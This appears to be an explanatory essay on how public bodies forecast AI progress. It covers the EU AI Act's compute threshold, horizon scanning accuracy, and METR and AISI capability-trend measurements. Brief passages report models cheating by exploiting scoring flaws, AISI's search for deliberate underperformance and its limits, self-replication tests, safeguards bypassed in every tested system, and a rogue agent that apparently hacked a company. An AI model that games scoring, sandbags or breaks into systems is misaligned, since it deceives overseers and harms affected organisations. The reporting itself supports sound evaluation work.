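# Horizon scanning, expert elicitation and scenarios in AI governance: how public bodies forecast without market feedback

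## What public bodies need to know about future AI, and what a market would tell them

Foresight is organised work on possible futures that informs present decisions. Public bodies use it in AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions through which societies steer artificial intelligence) because they have to write rules and spend money now for systems that nobody has built yet. Its methods include searching for early signs of change (horizon scanning), testing current models and extending the trend in the results, questioning experts in a structured way (expert elicitation), and writing accounts of how the future might go (scenarios).

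Governments used most of these methods long before AI became a policy subject, but AI is developing unusually fast. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to decide but may get it too late. But a government that acts before there is clear evidence of a risk may adopt measures that do not work, as the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate review of the science, points out.

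### A legal threshold and a defence budget

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places heavier duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and regulators must presume it does if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. According to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), fines for violations range from 7.5 million euros or 1.5% of turnover to 35 million euros or 7% of global turnover.

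Such a number is attractive because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. But it is useful only while training computation tracks capability, so whoever writes it into law makes an implicit prediction about later models. That prediction can fail in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross the threshold, and the regulator ends up supervising systems that are far from the most advanced. A dangerous model can also fall below the threshold, because developers learn to get more out of the same amount of training or let a model compute for longer when it answers, which the training count leaves out. The drafters foresaw some of this. The European Commission can classify a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule that it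 adopts without passing a new law.

The Commission has been slow to use that last power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that it would brief member states that September on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision, along with a procedure for rebutting the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change the following April, although the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and observers expected tens of models to pass it within months.

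This does not prove neglect. Companies need to know which rules apply to them, and a threshold that moves every year makes planning harder, as Bertuzzi acknowledges. Not every request for an update is meant to correct an error either, as the French and German motive shows. But the duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, two years after the Act became law. Models can change a lot in that time. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A rule that officials would enforce in 2026 therefore needed more than an accurate description of the models of 2023.

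Spending decisions have the same difficulty. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model that in testing had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) across major operating systems, according to the British security minister (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*). The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model, and the government used the institute's findings in an open letter to business leaders (Wired-Gov, 2026, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*). On 22 April Jarvis announced £90 million for cyber resilience, which the government said it would spend over three years through existing schemes (UK Government, 2026).

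By the usual standards of government, this was a well-informed decision. State testers had examined the newest model within weeks. But they could not determine from that examination what attackers will be able to do in 2028 and 2029, which is what the budget depends on most. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for the three years of the British programme, the length would double five to nine times, making the tasks between 35 and 500 times as long. The study covers software tasks, not attacks, and the trend may not continue. Even a planner who ignores both caveats faces a range so wide that its two ends require different defences.

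In July the British government announced Cyber Shield, a national defensive system that would use AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) to find weaknesses and coordinate repairs. *UK Announces AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, had not then detected any attack by a fully autonomous AI system. The government was therefore committing to a defence against something it expected but had not yet seen. Before the end of the month, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows how quickly a true statement about the present can become a poor guide to planning, though it does not settle whether Cyber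 Shield is a good use of money.

### The bodies that look ahead

Testing institutes measure what existing models can do, preferably before release. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the two terms cover the same technologies in law for now. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists among the center's tasks assessing foreign systems and evaluating capabilities that could threaten national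 security, especially in cyberattack and in biological and chemical weapons. The center has assessed GLM-5.2, for example, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download.

Access is the weak point of this arrangement. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements to evaluate models before deployment, such as those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judges that government experts receive mainly the test data that developers choose to share. A public body may therefore know less than the developer about current AI even before it tries to forecast future AI.

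Foresight units help the rest of government think about longer-term change. According to *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*, the UK's Government Office for Science trains civil servants, publishes toolkits and long studies of cross-cutting issues, and scans for emerging technologies. The Strategic Foresight Unit of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) offers governments comparable support. In Finland, the Prime Minister's Office coordinates foresight. The OECD concludes from Finland's experience that foresight is most effective inside existing ministries, and that a central body that controls it too closely risks becoming slow and losing touch with the sectors it writes about.

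Scientific panels review the published evidence and record where researchers agree and disagree. The two main examples are the UN panel, which describes itself as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and the International AI Safety Report, the work of 100 experts, which makes no policy recommendations, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* page. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between panels with no shared leadership.

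Regulators base obligations on their assessments. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand access to the most advanced models. The unit that would evaluate them had 36 staff, by Stan's count.

NIST's list of CAISI's tasks includes evaluations, guidelines and coordination with other agencies. The Government Office for Science offers tools for exploring many futures, and the UN panel has a mandate to assess evidence. None of these three descriptions explicitly includes publishing dated predictions with probabilities and later checking them against what happened.

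### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about the future that is definite enough to check, usually with a probability or a range. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, normally with no probability attached. In its broad sense, "foresight" covers forecasting, scenarios and scanning, but usage varies. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* uses "foresight" only for the application of particular tools and "futures" for the wider field.

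The difference is easiest to see when the same concern appears in both forms. Take autonomous cyberattack. As a forecast, with a number invented for the purpose, it might read:

> There is a 60% probability that by 31 December 2027 the NCSC will have publicly confirmed an attack on a British organisation in which an AI system carried out every stage without human direction.

As a scenario it might read:

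> It is the end of 2027. Criminal groups rent AI agents by the hour, and the agents find flaws in old software faster than hospitals and local councils can repair them. Insurers have stopped covering firms that lack automated defences. Small suppliers cannot afford these defences and are losing large customers. Ministers have a national defence system that could isolate an infected network within seconds, but no law allows them to switch off a private company's connection.

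At the end of 2027 anyone can check whether the forecast event happened. The scenario cannot be checked in this way because it does not claim that these things will happen, so it would not be wrong if insurers behaved differently. Its purpose is to expose a problem in advance, in this case the missing legal power. The forecast is more useful to a minister deciding how much to spend on defence, and the scenario to one who wants to know what would go wrong with the present plan, which is why the Government Office for Science recommends testing policies against several scenarios. Readers sometimes confuse the two, and treat a vivid story as a prediction or a probability as a description of what life would be like.

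Three more terms concern what happens to a forecast after publication. The first is resolution, the moment when the outcome is known and somebody can score the forecast. If the NCSC confirmed an attack in which a person had picked the target and an AI system had done everything else, forecasters would argue over whether "every stage" included the choice of target. A careful author defines such wording before publishing the forecast.

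A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70 of 100 events given a 70% probability occur. A single outcome is almost no evidence of calibration, since an event correctly given a 60% probability still fails to happen four times in ten. Even with ten independent questions at 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see anywhere from five to nine come true in about 92% of cases. A ministry that publishes a handful of forecasts a year would therefore need a long time to find out whether it is calibrated. Even calibrated forecasts may not be useful, because a forecaster who knows only the long-run average and gives that figure for every question can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

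Revision is a published change to an earlier forecast, scenario or assessment. If the body behind the 60% forecast publicly raised it to 80% in March 2027, that would be a revision, but a change of mind shared only among its analysts would not. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes of its own work that, in a field moving this fast, "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". It plans thematic briefs on fast-moving issues, and its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. A later report revises an earlier claim only if readers can find that claim and see how it has changed.

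Changing a policy takes a further step after people revise their view of it. In the European case, governments and experts had revised their view of the compute threshold well before anyone changed the threshold.

### Market feedback

Market feedback is the gains, losses and price movements that show a competing firm or trader whether its view of the future was right. For example, if a company that makes AI chips overestimates demand, it is left with unsold stock, has to cut prices, and its share price falls. If it underestimates demand, customers buy from a rival. Either way the company loses money, often within a few quarters, and cannot easily explain the error away. By contrast, when a ministry wrongly expects AI systems to remain poor at cyberattack for five more years, its revenue does not fall, and it has no rival to lose citizens to. The losses fall on hospitals, companies and the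 public, perhaps years later, and may be impossible to trace to the ministry's assessment. The ministry might even receive a larger budget afterwards. If it instead pays for defences against attacks that never come, it can say that the defences deterred them.

Jarvis told the companies at CYBERUK that they had "the speed of the market", which government could not replicate. He was talking about how fast they build, but firms in a competitive market also tend to find out sooner when they have misjudged it. Ministries face pressure from elections, auditors, courts and the press, but a failed forecast doesn't automatically trigger any of it. Whether forecasts become outdated without a market is a separate question, and each premise of that argument needs checking. The narrower, practical question is what makes a ministry revise its forecast when it has misjudged what AI systems will be able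 to do but loses neither money nor customers as a result.

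## Horizon scanning: searching for early signs of change

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change that are not yet on an organisation's agenda. It can give a ministry reason to revise its view of AI. Many of these signs are weak signals, meaning that they are ambiguous and the change may or may not become important. Suppose that staff at one hospital have begun to let an AI agent order medicines without a doctor's signature. Nobody could tell from a single report whether this is a local oddity that the hospital will stop next month or the start of a practice that will be normal everywhere in three years.

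Monitoring, by contrast, follows a change the organisation already knows about. An official who records each new model's score on Humanity's Last Exam is monitoring. If she estimates the probability that a model will reach a certain score by next June, she is forecasting. If she looks for developments that nobody has asked her to measure, such as the unsigned orders at the hospital, she is scanning. A scan produces a list of things to look into, usually without probabilities.

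Cuhls (2020), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, a study that draws on 27 scanning programmes, describes foresight as a cycle in which people gather intelligence, make sense of it, select priorities and implement them. Scanning belongs mainly to the first stage and does not involve debating which future people want or producing a strategy. Cuhls uses a broad definition, written for the European Commission, that also includes established trends and persistent problems. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on anticipating biological invasions, uses a stricter one. It argues that many studies labelled horizon scans are really environmental scanning, because they collect near-term information about particular species. The AI equivalent would be a list of the models that companies expect to release next quarter. The definition matters when interpreting the evidence on accuracy, because researchers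 have most often checked scans of new medicines, which look only a few years ahead.

### How a scan works

A team first decides how widely to search. Among the programmes that Cuhls studied, Singapore's government scanned many fields, while the company Philips scanned a field as narrow as kitchen equipment. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues, 2026) proposes that health scanners state five things at the start: the time horizon, the kind of innovation, the population it would affect, the data sources, and the people with an interest in the result. A health ministry scanning for AI might look two years ahead for systems that would treat hospital patients without a clinician's approval. It might search incident reports and procurement notices, and list the officials who license medical devices as people with an interest in the result.

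The choice of sources depends on the time horizon. Technologies close to the market appear in registers of clinical trials, while newer ideas are more likely to turn up in patents, preprints, conference talks and venture capital deals. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* also recommends crowd forecasts and generative AI as sources. Foresight practitioners quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) worry that English-language and Western data hide weak signals from other regions. For example, a team that reads only English would probably learn late about work that Chinese AI developers discuss in Chinese.

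The team then collects material and discards most of it. Cuhls describes a Romanian programme in which 17 master's students evaluated 17,000 news items a month on a game-like platform, working in rotating pairs in which one student extracted items and the other assessed them. About 2% of the items, or roughly 340, passed as weak signals, and the team selected 30 of those as the month's best, fewer than one in 500 of the original items. With so much discarded, filtering probably accounts for most of the signals that a scan wrongly loses, because a strange item that matters looks much like one that does not. The organisers seem to have been aware of this danger, since they tracked how the students' choices converged and whether attitudes such as stubbornness influenced them.

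Software then grouped the stored items by subject, compared them for similarity and traced them to their original sources. This prevents the common mistake of counting twenty articles that repeat one press release as more than one signal. Three unrelated reports from different countries are much better evidence of change.

Experts next score the remaining items for novelty and likely impact. A group of conservation scientists does this every year, and *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) explains the procedure. Twenty core participants, with ideas from hundreds of other people, put forward 81 issues and described each in about 200 words. Every participant scored every issue from 1 to 1,000. The organisers converted the scores to ranks, so that participants who gave extreme scores would not have more influence, then averaged the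 ranks and kept 43 issues. For each issue, two participants who had not proposed it researched it and assessed how likely it was to become prominent. The participants then met to discuss the issues, and the person who had suggested an issue could not be among the first three to discuss it. Everyone then scored again in private, and the 15 issues with the best average ranks went into the published list. The procedure adapts the Delphi technique, which questions experts in repeated rounds.

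An issue received a high score on the scoring scale only if it was both poorly known and likely to have substantial effects, so a low score could mean that the issue was trivial or already well known. This suits a list meant to tell conservationists something new, but a minister who took it for a ranking of dangers would misread it. AI agents would score low on such a scale in 2026 however much damage they could do, because they are no longer poorly known. A body that scans for new issues therefore still has to monitor those it already knows about.

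How broadly an issue is worded also affects its score. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, which followed the same procedure with 27 participants, warns that a very broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" contains many narrower ones and typically scores higher than a specific one. Unless the organisers correct for this, the list fills with uncontroversial headings that are too broad to act on.

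The last step is the handover to policy staff. In England, the Innovation Observatory, the national scanning centre for health technology, sends briefings on medicines to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses medicines for the health service and has to decide what to do with each topic. Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues (2023) report in *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* that the Observatory sent these briefings 17 to 20 months before a medicine's expected approval until November 2021, when the two bodies extended the period to as much as 24 months.

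Few general government scans have a recipient like this, and Cuhls found that their results are often under-used. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers* reports that policymakers in the Netherlands tend to rely on evidence-based forecasts and neglect the output of scans. This is reasonable for each official, since a weak signal is by definition poor evidence, but it means that the government acts on a signal only when it is no longer early.

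### Scanning now, and the use of AI

Public bodies have many horizon scans to draw on. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by bodies ranging from government units to international initiatives. *Scan of scans*, which the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI contributed to that work, brought together 64 publicly available technology scans. The OECD paper points to advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering as key technologies. It also concludes that early signals are hard to interpret and that the field needs robust standards.

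Even an experienced organisation needs standards. Gonzalez-Moral and her colleagues at the Innovation Observatory applied their draft checklist to 17 of the Observatory's own reports. All 17 explained which items were eligible, but the reports scored only 38% for stating their scope and 38% for giving their search strategy. None had registered a protocol or assessed how certain its findings were. An outsider could not repeat such a scan, or tell whether the team had searched the right sources and found nothing.

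The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board runs an annual horizon scan. Its *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) used input from 192 scientists and technologists and looks 12 months and five years ahead. The board calls it "not predictive". Its key messages include that AI is shifting from separate tools to systems that institutions build into their work, and that gaps in governance are the dominant source of risk. This summary of what many scientists worry about may help UN officials set priorities, but it offers little early warning, because governments had been debating gaps in AI governance for years. It is also hard to imagine an event in the next 12 months that would show either message to be wrong. The survey method may contribute to these weaknesses. The Global Young Academy's call for participants, *SAB 2026 Horizon Survey*, gave the time needed as ten minutes, which is enough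 to name a theme but hardly enough to describe an odd observation and explain why it might matter.

Foresight staff increasingly use AI to do the reading. In mid-2025, the World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 foresight experts from 55 countries for the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Two-thirds used AI in their work. Of these, 69% used it for trend analysis or clustering and 60% for horizon scanning, so about 40% of all respondents used it for scanning. The respondents came from three professional networks, so they are probably better connected and more interested in new methods than the average official. Even in this group, only 53% of public-sector respondents said they had the relevant skills, compared with 93% in the private sector.

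The respondents valued AI mainly for saving time. Those who used it for simple research tasks estimated the gain at about 10 to 15%, which is small given that AI can read thousands of articles in the time a student needs for one. Checking may take up much of the time saved, since respondents complained most often about unreliable or shallow output. They also reported that AI has trouble with low-probability signals and potential disruptions because it builds on existing knowledge. If so, this is a serious weakness for horizon scanning, because a system that selects items resembling past successes will discard an item unlike any of them. Keyword searches have the same weakness, and tired students may too.

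However, the survey collected opinions, and models have improved since mid-2025. A direct test would give an AI system and a human team the same news from several years ago and compare what each picks out. Training on later text would reveal what became important, so the model's training data would have to end before the news begins. Some practitioners also told Cuhls they feared that decision-makers would consider a larger foresight process unnecessary once software supplied the information. She thinks those decision-makers would be mistaken, because the findings of a scan remain vague until someone turns them into advice for a particular client.

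### Hits, false alarms and misses

A horizon scan can miss important changes, or it can flag changes that turn out not to matter. Sensitivity, the share of important changes that the scan caught, measures the first kind of failure. Precision, the share of its alerts that turned out to matter, measures the second.

Suppose a team considers 1,000 developments in AI and lists 50 of them. Five years later, 20 of the 1,000 have become important, and 10 of those were on the list.

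| | Became important | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Not on the list | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

This scan caught 10 of the 20 important developments, a sensitivity of 50%, and 10 of the 50 developments it listed were important, a precision of 20%. If the team had listed 150 developments instead, it might have caught 15 of the important ones, raising sensitivity to 75% but lowering precision to 10%. Whether the longer list is better depends on the consequences of missing an important development and of investigating an unimportant one. If an analyst needs two days to look into each alert, the additional 100 alerts take 200 days and yield five more important developments, or 40 days of work for each. That work is well worth doing if it keeps a government from writing a law around the wrong measure, but it is wasted if nobody reads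 the analyst's notes.

Anyone with the published list can work out its precision by waiting to see which developments become important. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on the ten developments the team missed, which are not on the list. Somebody has to identify what became important without consulting the scan, and then decide whether signs of each change were visible at the time. People will disagree about both. A public body also has little reason to pay for this work, since missing a change usually has no consequences for it.

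Sutherland and his colleagues suggested in 2014 that the value of scans could be measured by whether the proportion of emerging issues they miss falls over time. In *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012) used a practical way to approximate a count of misses in health. They compared the output of England's National Horizon Scanning Centre with databases kept by its users and by partners abroad, which stood in for a list of significant new drugs. A drug that appears in those databases but not in the centre's output may be one the centre missed. However, organisations that read the same sources may miss the same drugs, and the comparison would not reveal those misses.

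Comparing a scan with another organisation's list can also make the scan look better than it is if the comparison counts only how many of the scan's items match the list. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, report that Singapore's health scan identified 1,703 technologies between 2020 and 2023. Of 20 that the Singaporean agency had evaluated, 14 (70%) belonged to the top ten trends named by a Canadian agency. But those 14 fell into just five fields. If each field corresponds to one Canadian trend, the 20 technologies covered only 50% of the trends. Neither percentage measures whether the trends themselves became important.

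### Scans that researchers checked afterwards

In *Ten Years On* (2019), the conservation group traced the 15 topics from its first scan, in 2009, through the scientific literature and the news. Five appeared to have had widespread effects, among them microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged. Precision was 33% if only widespread effects count and 73% if moderate ones do as well. Both figures are respectable, given that the group had chosen topics few people knew about. The review covered only topics on the group's own list, so it cannot give the scan's sensitivity. The researchers also found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues and more involved in them. Both the scan and ten years of news about plastic in the sea may have contributed to that change.

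Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, measured the sensitivity of the main British early warning system for health technology by treating its predictions like the results of a medical test. Experts judged each technology's actual impact three to five years after the prediction. The system had correctly predicted 71% of the technologies that had an important impact and correctly dismissed 73% of the rest. Only 14% of the technologies it expected to have an important impact did. When it predicted that a technology would not have one, it was right 98% of the time.

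These figures are consistent because few of the technologies became important. The percentages imply that about 6% did, and at that share even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits. If the share had been 2%, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 5%. The small number of important cases also makes the sensitivity uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 92%. Correctly predicting five of seven important technologies would give that estimate and interval.

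Simpson and colleagues considered this level of accuracy acceptable. For a first filter it probably is, since a technology on the alert list was several times as likely to matter as one that the system had dismissed. The researchers also noted that the experts' judgement was an imperfect standard. Some warnings could have undermined their own accuracy, because the system existed partly to help the health service control the spread of new technologies. If a warning led hospitals to hold back, the technology had less impact and the warning looked like a false alarm. The true share of misses may have been higher, because the researchers scored predictions and would have had none to score for a technology that the centre never noticed.

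Later studies of health scanning mostly follow what happened to the alerts. Khan and colleagues traced 693 topics that the Innovation Observatory had sent to NICE between 2017 and 2021. NICE prioritised 94% of them, which shows that the two organisations agreed about what was relevant. By November 2021, 10% had led to published guidance and about 20% had been dropped or put on hold, mainly because companies withdrew their applications or gave NICE no evidence. Many others were still in progress, so the 10% is not a success rate. In Spain, *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the national programme identified 338 technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the programme's main sources, 31% later received a full assessment, and the scan had found all of them three years earlier, which is a useful lead. But a full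 assessment shows only that an agency thought a technology worth studying, not that medical care changed, and the scan itself may have prompted some of the assessments.

### What carries over to AI

The same arithmetic applies to AI, where important changes are a small share of the developments that someone might report. A scan that catches most of them will therefore raise many false alarms, and a government that punishes its staff for false alarms will get a short list and miss more important changes. Warnings can also change the outcome. If a scan leads hospitals to repair their software before AI agents learn to attack it, the scan will look wrong because no attacks occurred.

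The accuracy figures apply much less well to AI. A medicine has a name, a stated use and a series of registered trials, and it cannot go on sale until a regulator approves it. British scanners also have a database in which companies enter their future products. Still, Doos and colleagues (2016) found that predictions of when drugs would be authorised were imperfect, even for near events and well-informed sources. AI developers do not have to follow a comparable sequence of public steps. A new capability may have no agreed name, and it may appear in a product within months of the first experiment. An AI scan would therefore probably have lower sensitivity than the British system, although no study has measured it. However, reviewers could judge many of its alerts within two years instead of waiting ten.

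The reasoning models of late 2024 show what such a review would involve. These language models are trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, so more computing time per question gives better results. The EU's compute threshold does not count this computing time. OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

Public signs had existed for more than two years. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt included examples with the intermediate steps written out. In May 2023, OpenAI researchers published a method for training a model to check each step of a mathematical solution, so that it could pick the best of many attempts. In August 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues reported that on some problems, giving a small model more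 computation while it answered improved its results more than making it 14 times larger.

In 2022 this was a weak signal in the strict sense. Writing out the steps looked like a clever way to word a question, and there was little evidence that developers could build a new kind of model on it. By August 2024 the evidence was far stronger, but the release was only weeks away. The earlier signs were ambiguous but would have been more useful, because legislators were still negotiating the AI Act in 2022 and 2023 and could have asked whether the threshold should include the computation a model uses when answering.

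It is unclear whether any public scan listed the development in time. None of the scanning studies cited above records such an entry before September 2024, but none was designed to find one, so this is weak evidence that the scans missed it. To find out, someone would have to read the scans published between January 2022 and August 2024. The OECD's collection of 129 exercises covers that period.

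## Measuring capability and extending the trend

Once officials know which change they are looking for, they can measure it. A testing institute gives each new AI model the same tasks, records how many it completes and draws a curve through the results. The institute can then extend the curve to estimate next year's results. By comparing each new model's result with the curve, it learns within months whether its estimate still holds, although no customer or rival penalises it for a mistake.

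### From a set of tasks to a curve

Public institutes have borrowed much of this method from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR introduced its central measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

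The method starts with a fixed set of tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cyber security, and a program can check whether a solution works. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. Some tasks have no reliable timings, so METR uses experts' estimates for them.

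METR then runs each new model six times on every task, and staff look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. This takes at least one to two weeks. Next, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because a model can be that reliable only on easier tasks.

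Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a second curve. It chose an exponential curve, which fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line did. A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, which is called its doubling time.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do anything a person does in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third and never completed another third. The human times also come from people new to the task, so an employee who knows the project would often be faster.

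A doubling time turns today's horizon into a projection:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon today, t is the number of months ahead, and d is the doubling time in months. For a horizon of one hour today, the formula gives:

| Months ahead | d = 8 months | d = 4.7 months | d = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 hours | 1.8 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 2.8 hours | 5.9 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 | 8 hours | 34 hours | 64 hours |

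With a doubling time of eight months, models two years from now would complete tasks that take a person one working day, compared with eight working days if the doubling time is four months. Yet after the first four months, the two assumptions give task lengths of 1.4 hours and 2 hours, a difference that measurement error can easily hide. A government that sets a two-year budget therefore has to choose between the rates before it can use tests to distinguish them clearly.

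An error in H₀ matters less because it doesn't grow. If the true horizon today is 2.3 times the measured one, every projected value is 2.3 times too low, and with a doubling time of four months, each milestone arrives about five months earlier than projected. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that errors of this size could arise if METR's human timings were all off by as much as individual people's times differ from one another. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

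This is an informal analysis, but the author published the code, and the result makes sense because a mistake that affects all models equally shifts the line without changing its slope. Still, raising d by 10%, from 4 months to 4.4, cuts the two-year projection from 64 hours to 44. The author also names a bias that could change the slope, though only METR's unpublished data would reveal it. If METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the estimated horizons of the newest models would be too low.

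### Two years of government tests

AISI, the UK's testing institute, applied METR's method to its own cyber tasks in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests on more than 30 models. In a factsheet of 18 December 2025, the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), officials presented the report as the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are developing. The largest changes were these:

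| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success at software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5%, late 2023 | over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Success at cyber tasks for an apprentice | under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Success at simplified tests of self-replication (a model copying itself to other computers) | under 5%, early 2023 | over 60%, summer 2025 |
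| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse, in two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |

In biology, the best models scored up to 60% higher than people with doctorates on open-ended questions. AISI also tested whether models help beginners by asking people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing workable instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. This test measures real risk more closely than question scores do, though writing workable instructions is easier than carrying them out.

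AISI searched 2,700 transcripts for signs that models had deliberately underperformed in tests without being told to. It found none, but its monitoring could have missed a model that kept such reasoning out of its written steps. Safeguards had improved in some systems, but AISI's testers found a way around them in every system they tried.

The most useful result for planning cyber defence was the growth in the length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time, from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months. It called that figure an "estimated upper bound", so it suspected that growth might be faster. It also told readers not to treat the report as a forecast. That warning is fair because the trend describes past models, but a department deciding what to defend against in 2028 has few better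 numbers to start from.

AISI did not label individual models in its charts, so outsiders could not easily place a new model on the curve and check the trend. AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but no second edition seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026. It has published its newer cyber results in separate posts.

### How the cyber estimate changed

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains that its analysts had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months by that February. The revision raised the implied annual growth in task length from a factor of 2.8 to almost six.

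AISI does not attribute the first change to a single cause. The required success rate cannot explain it, because the November figure was eight months at both 50% and 80%. Much of it probably comes from the different periods the estimates cover. The curve in the trends report went back to early 2023, whereas the February estimate began in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. A curve through both periods averages slow growth with fast growth. METR's results have the same pattern. Its original paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's data since late 2024. Two other differences may have contributed. AISI had newer models to include, and by May it had timed people on more than a third of the tasks, whereas the trends report relied on experts' estimates of how long each task takes.

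An analyst who fits the trend to a longer period has more models and less noise, but may describe a rate that no longer applies. Starting later catches a change sooner, but risks mistaking two or three unusually good models for a change. AISI tested its estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the result. Even so, projecting two years ahead from one hour gives anywhere from 28 to 58 hours across that range.

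Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed far above what either doubling time implied. AISI's set included six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps. It solved the harder one in 3 of 10 attempts.

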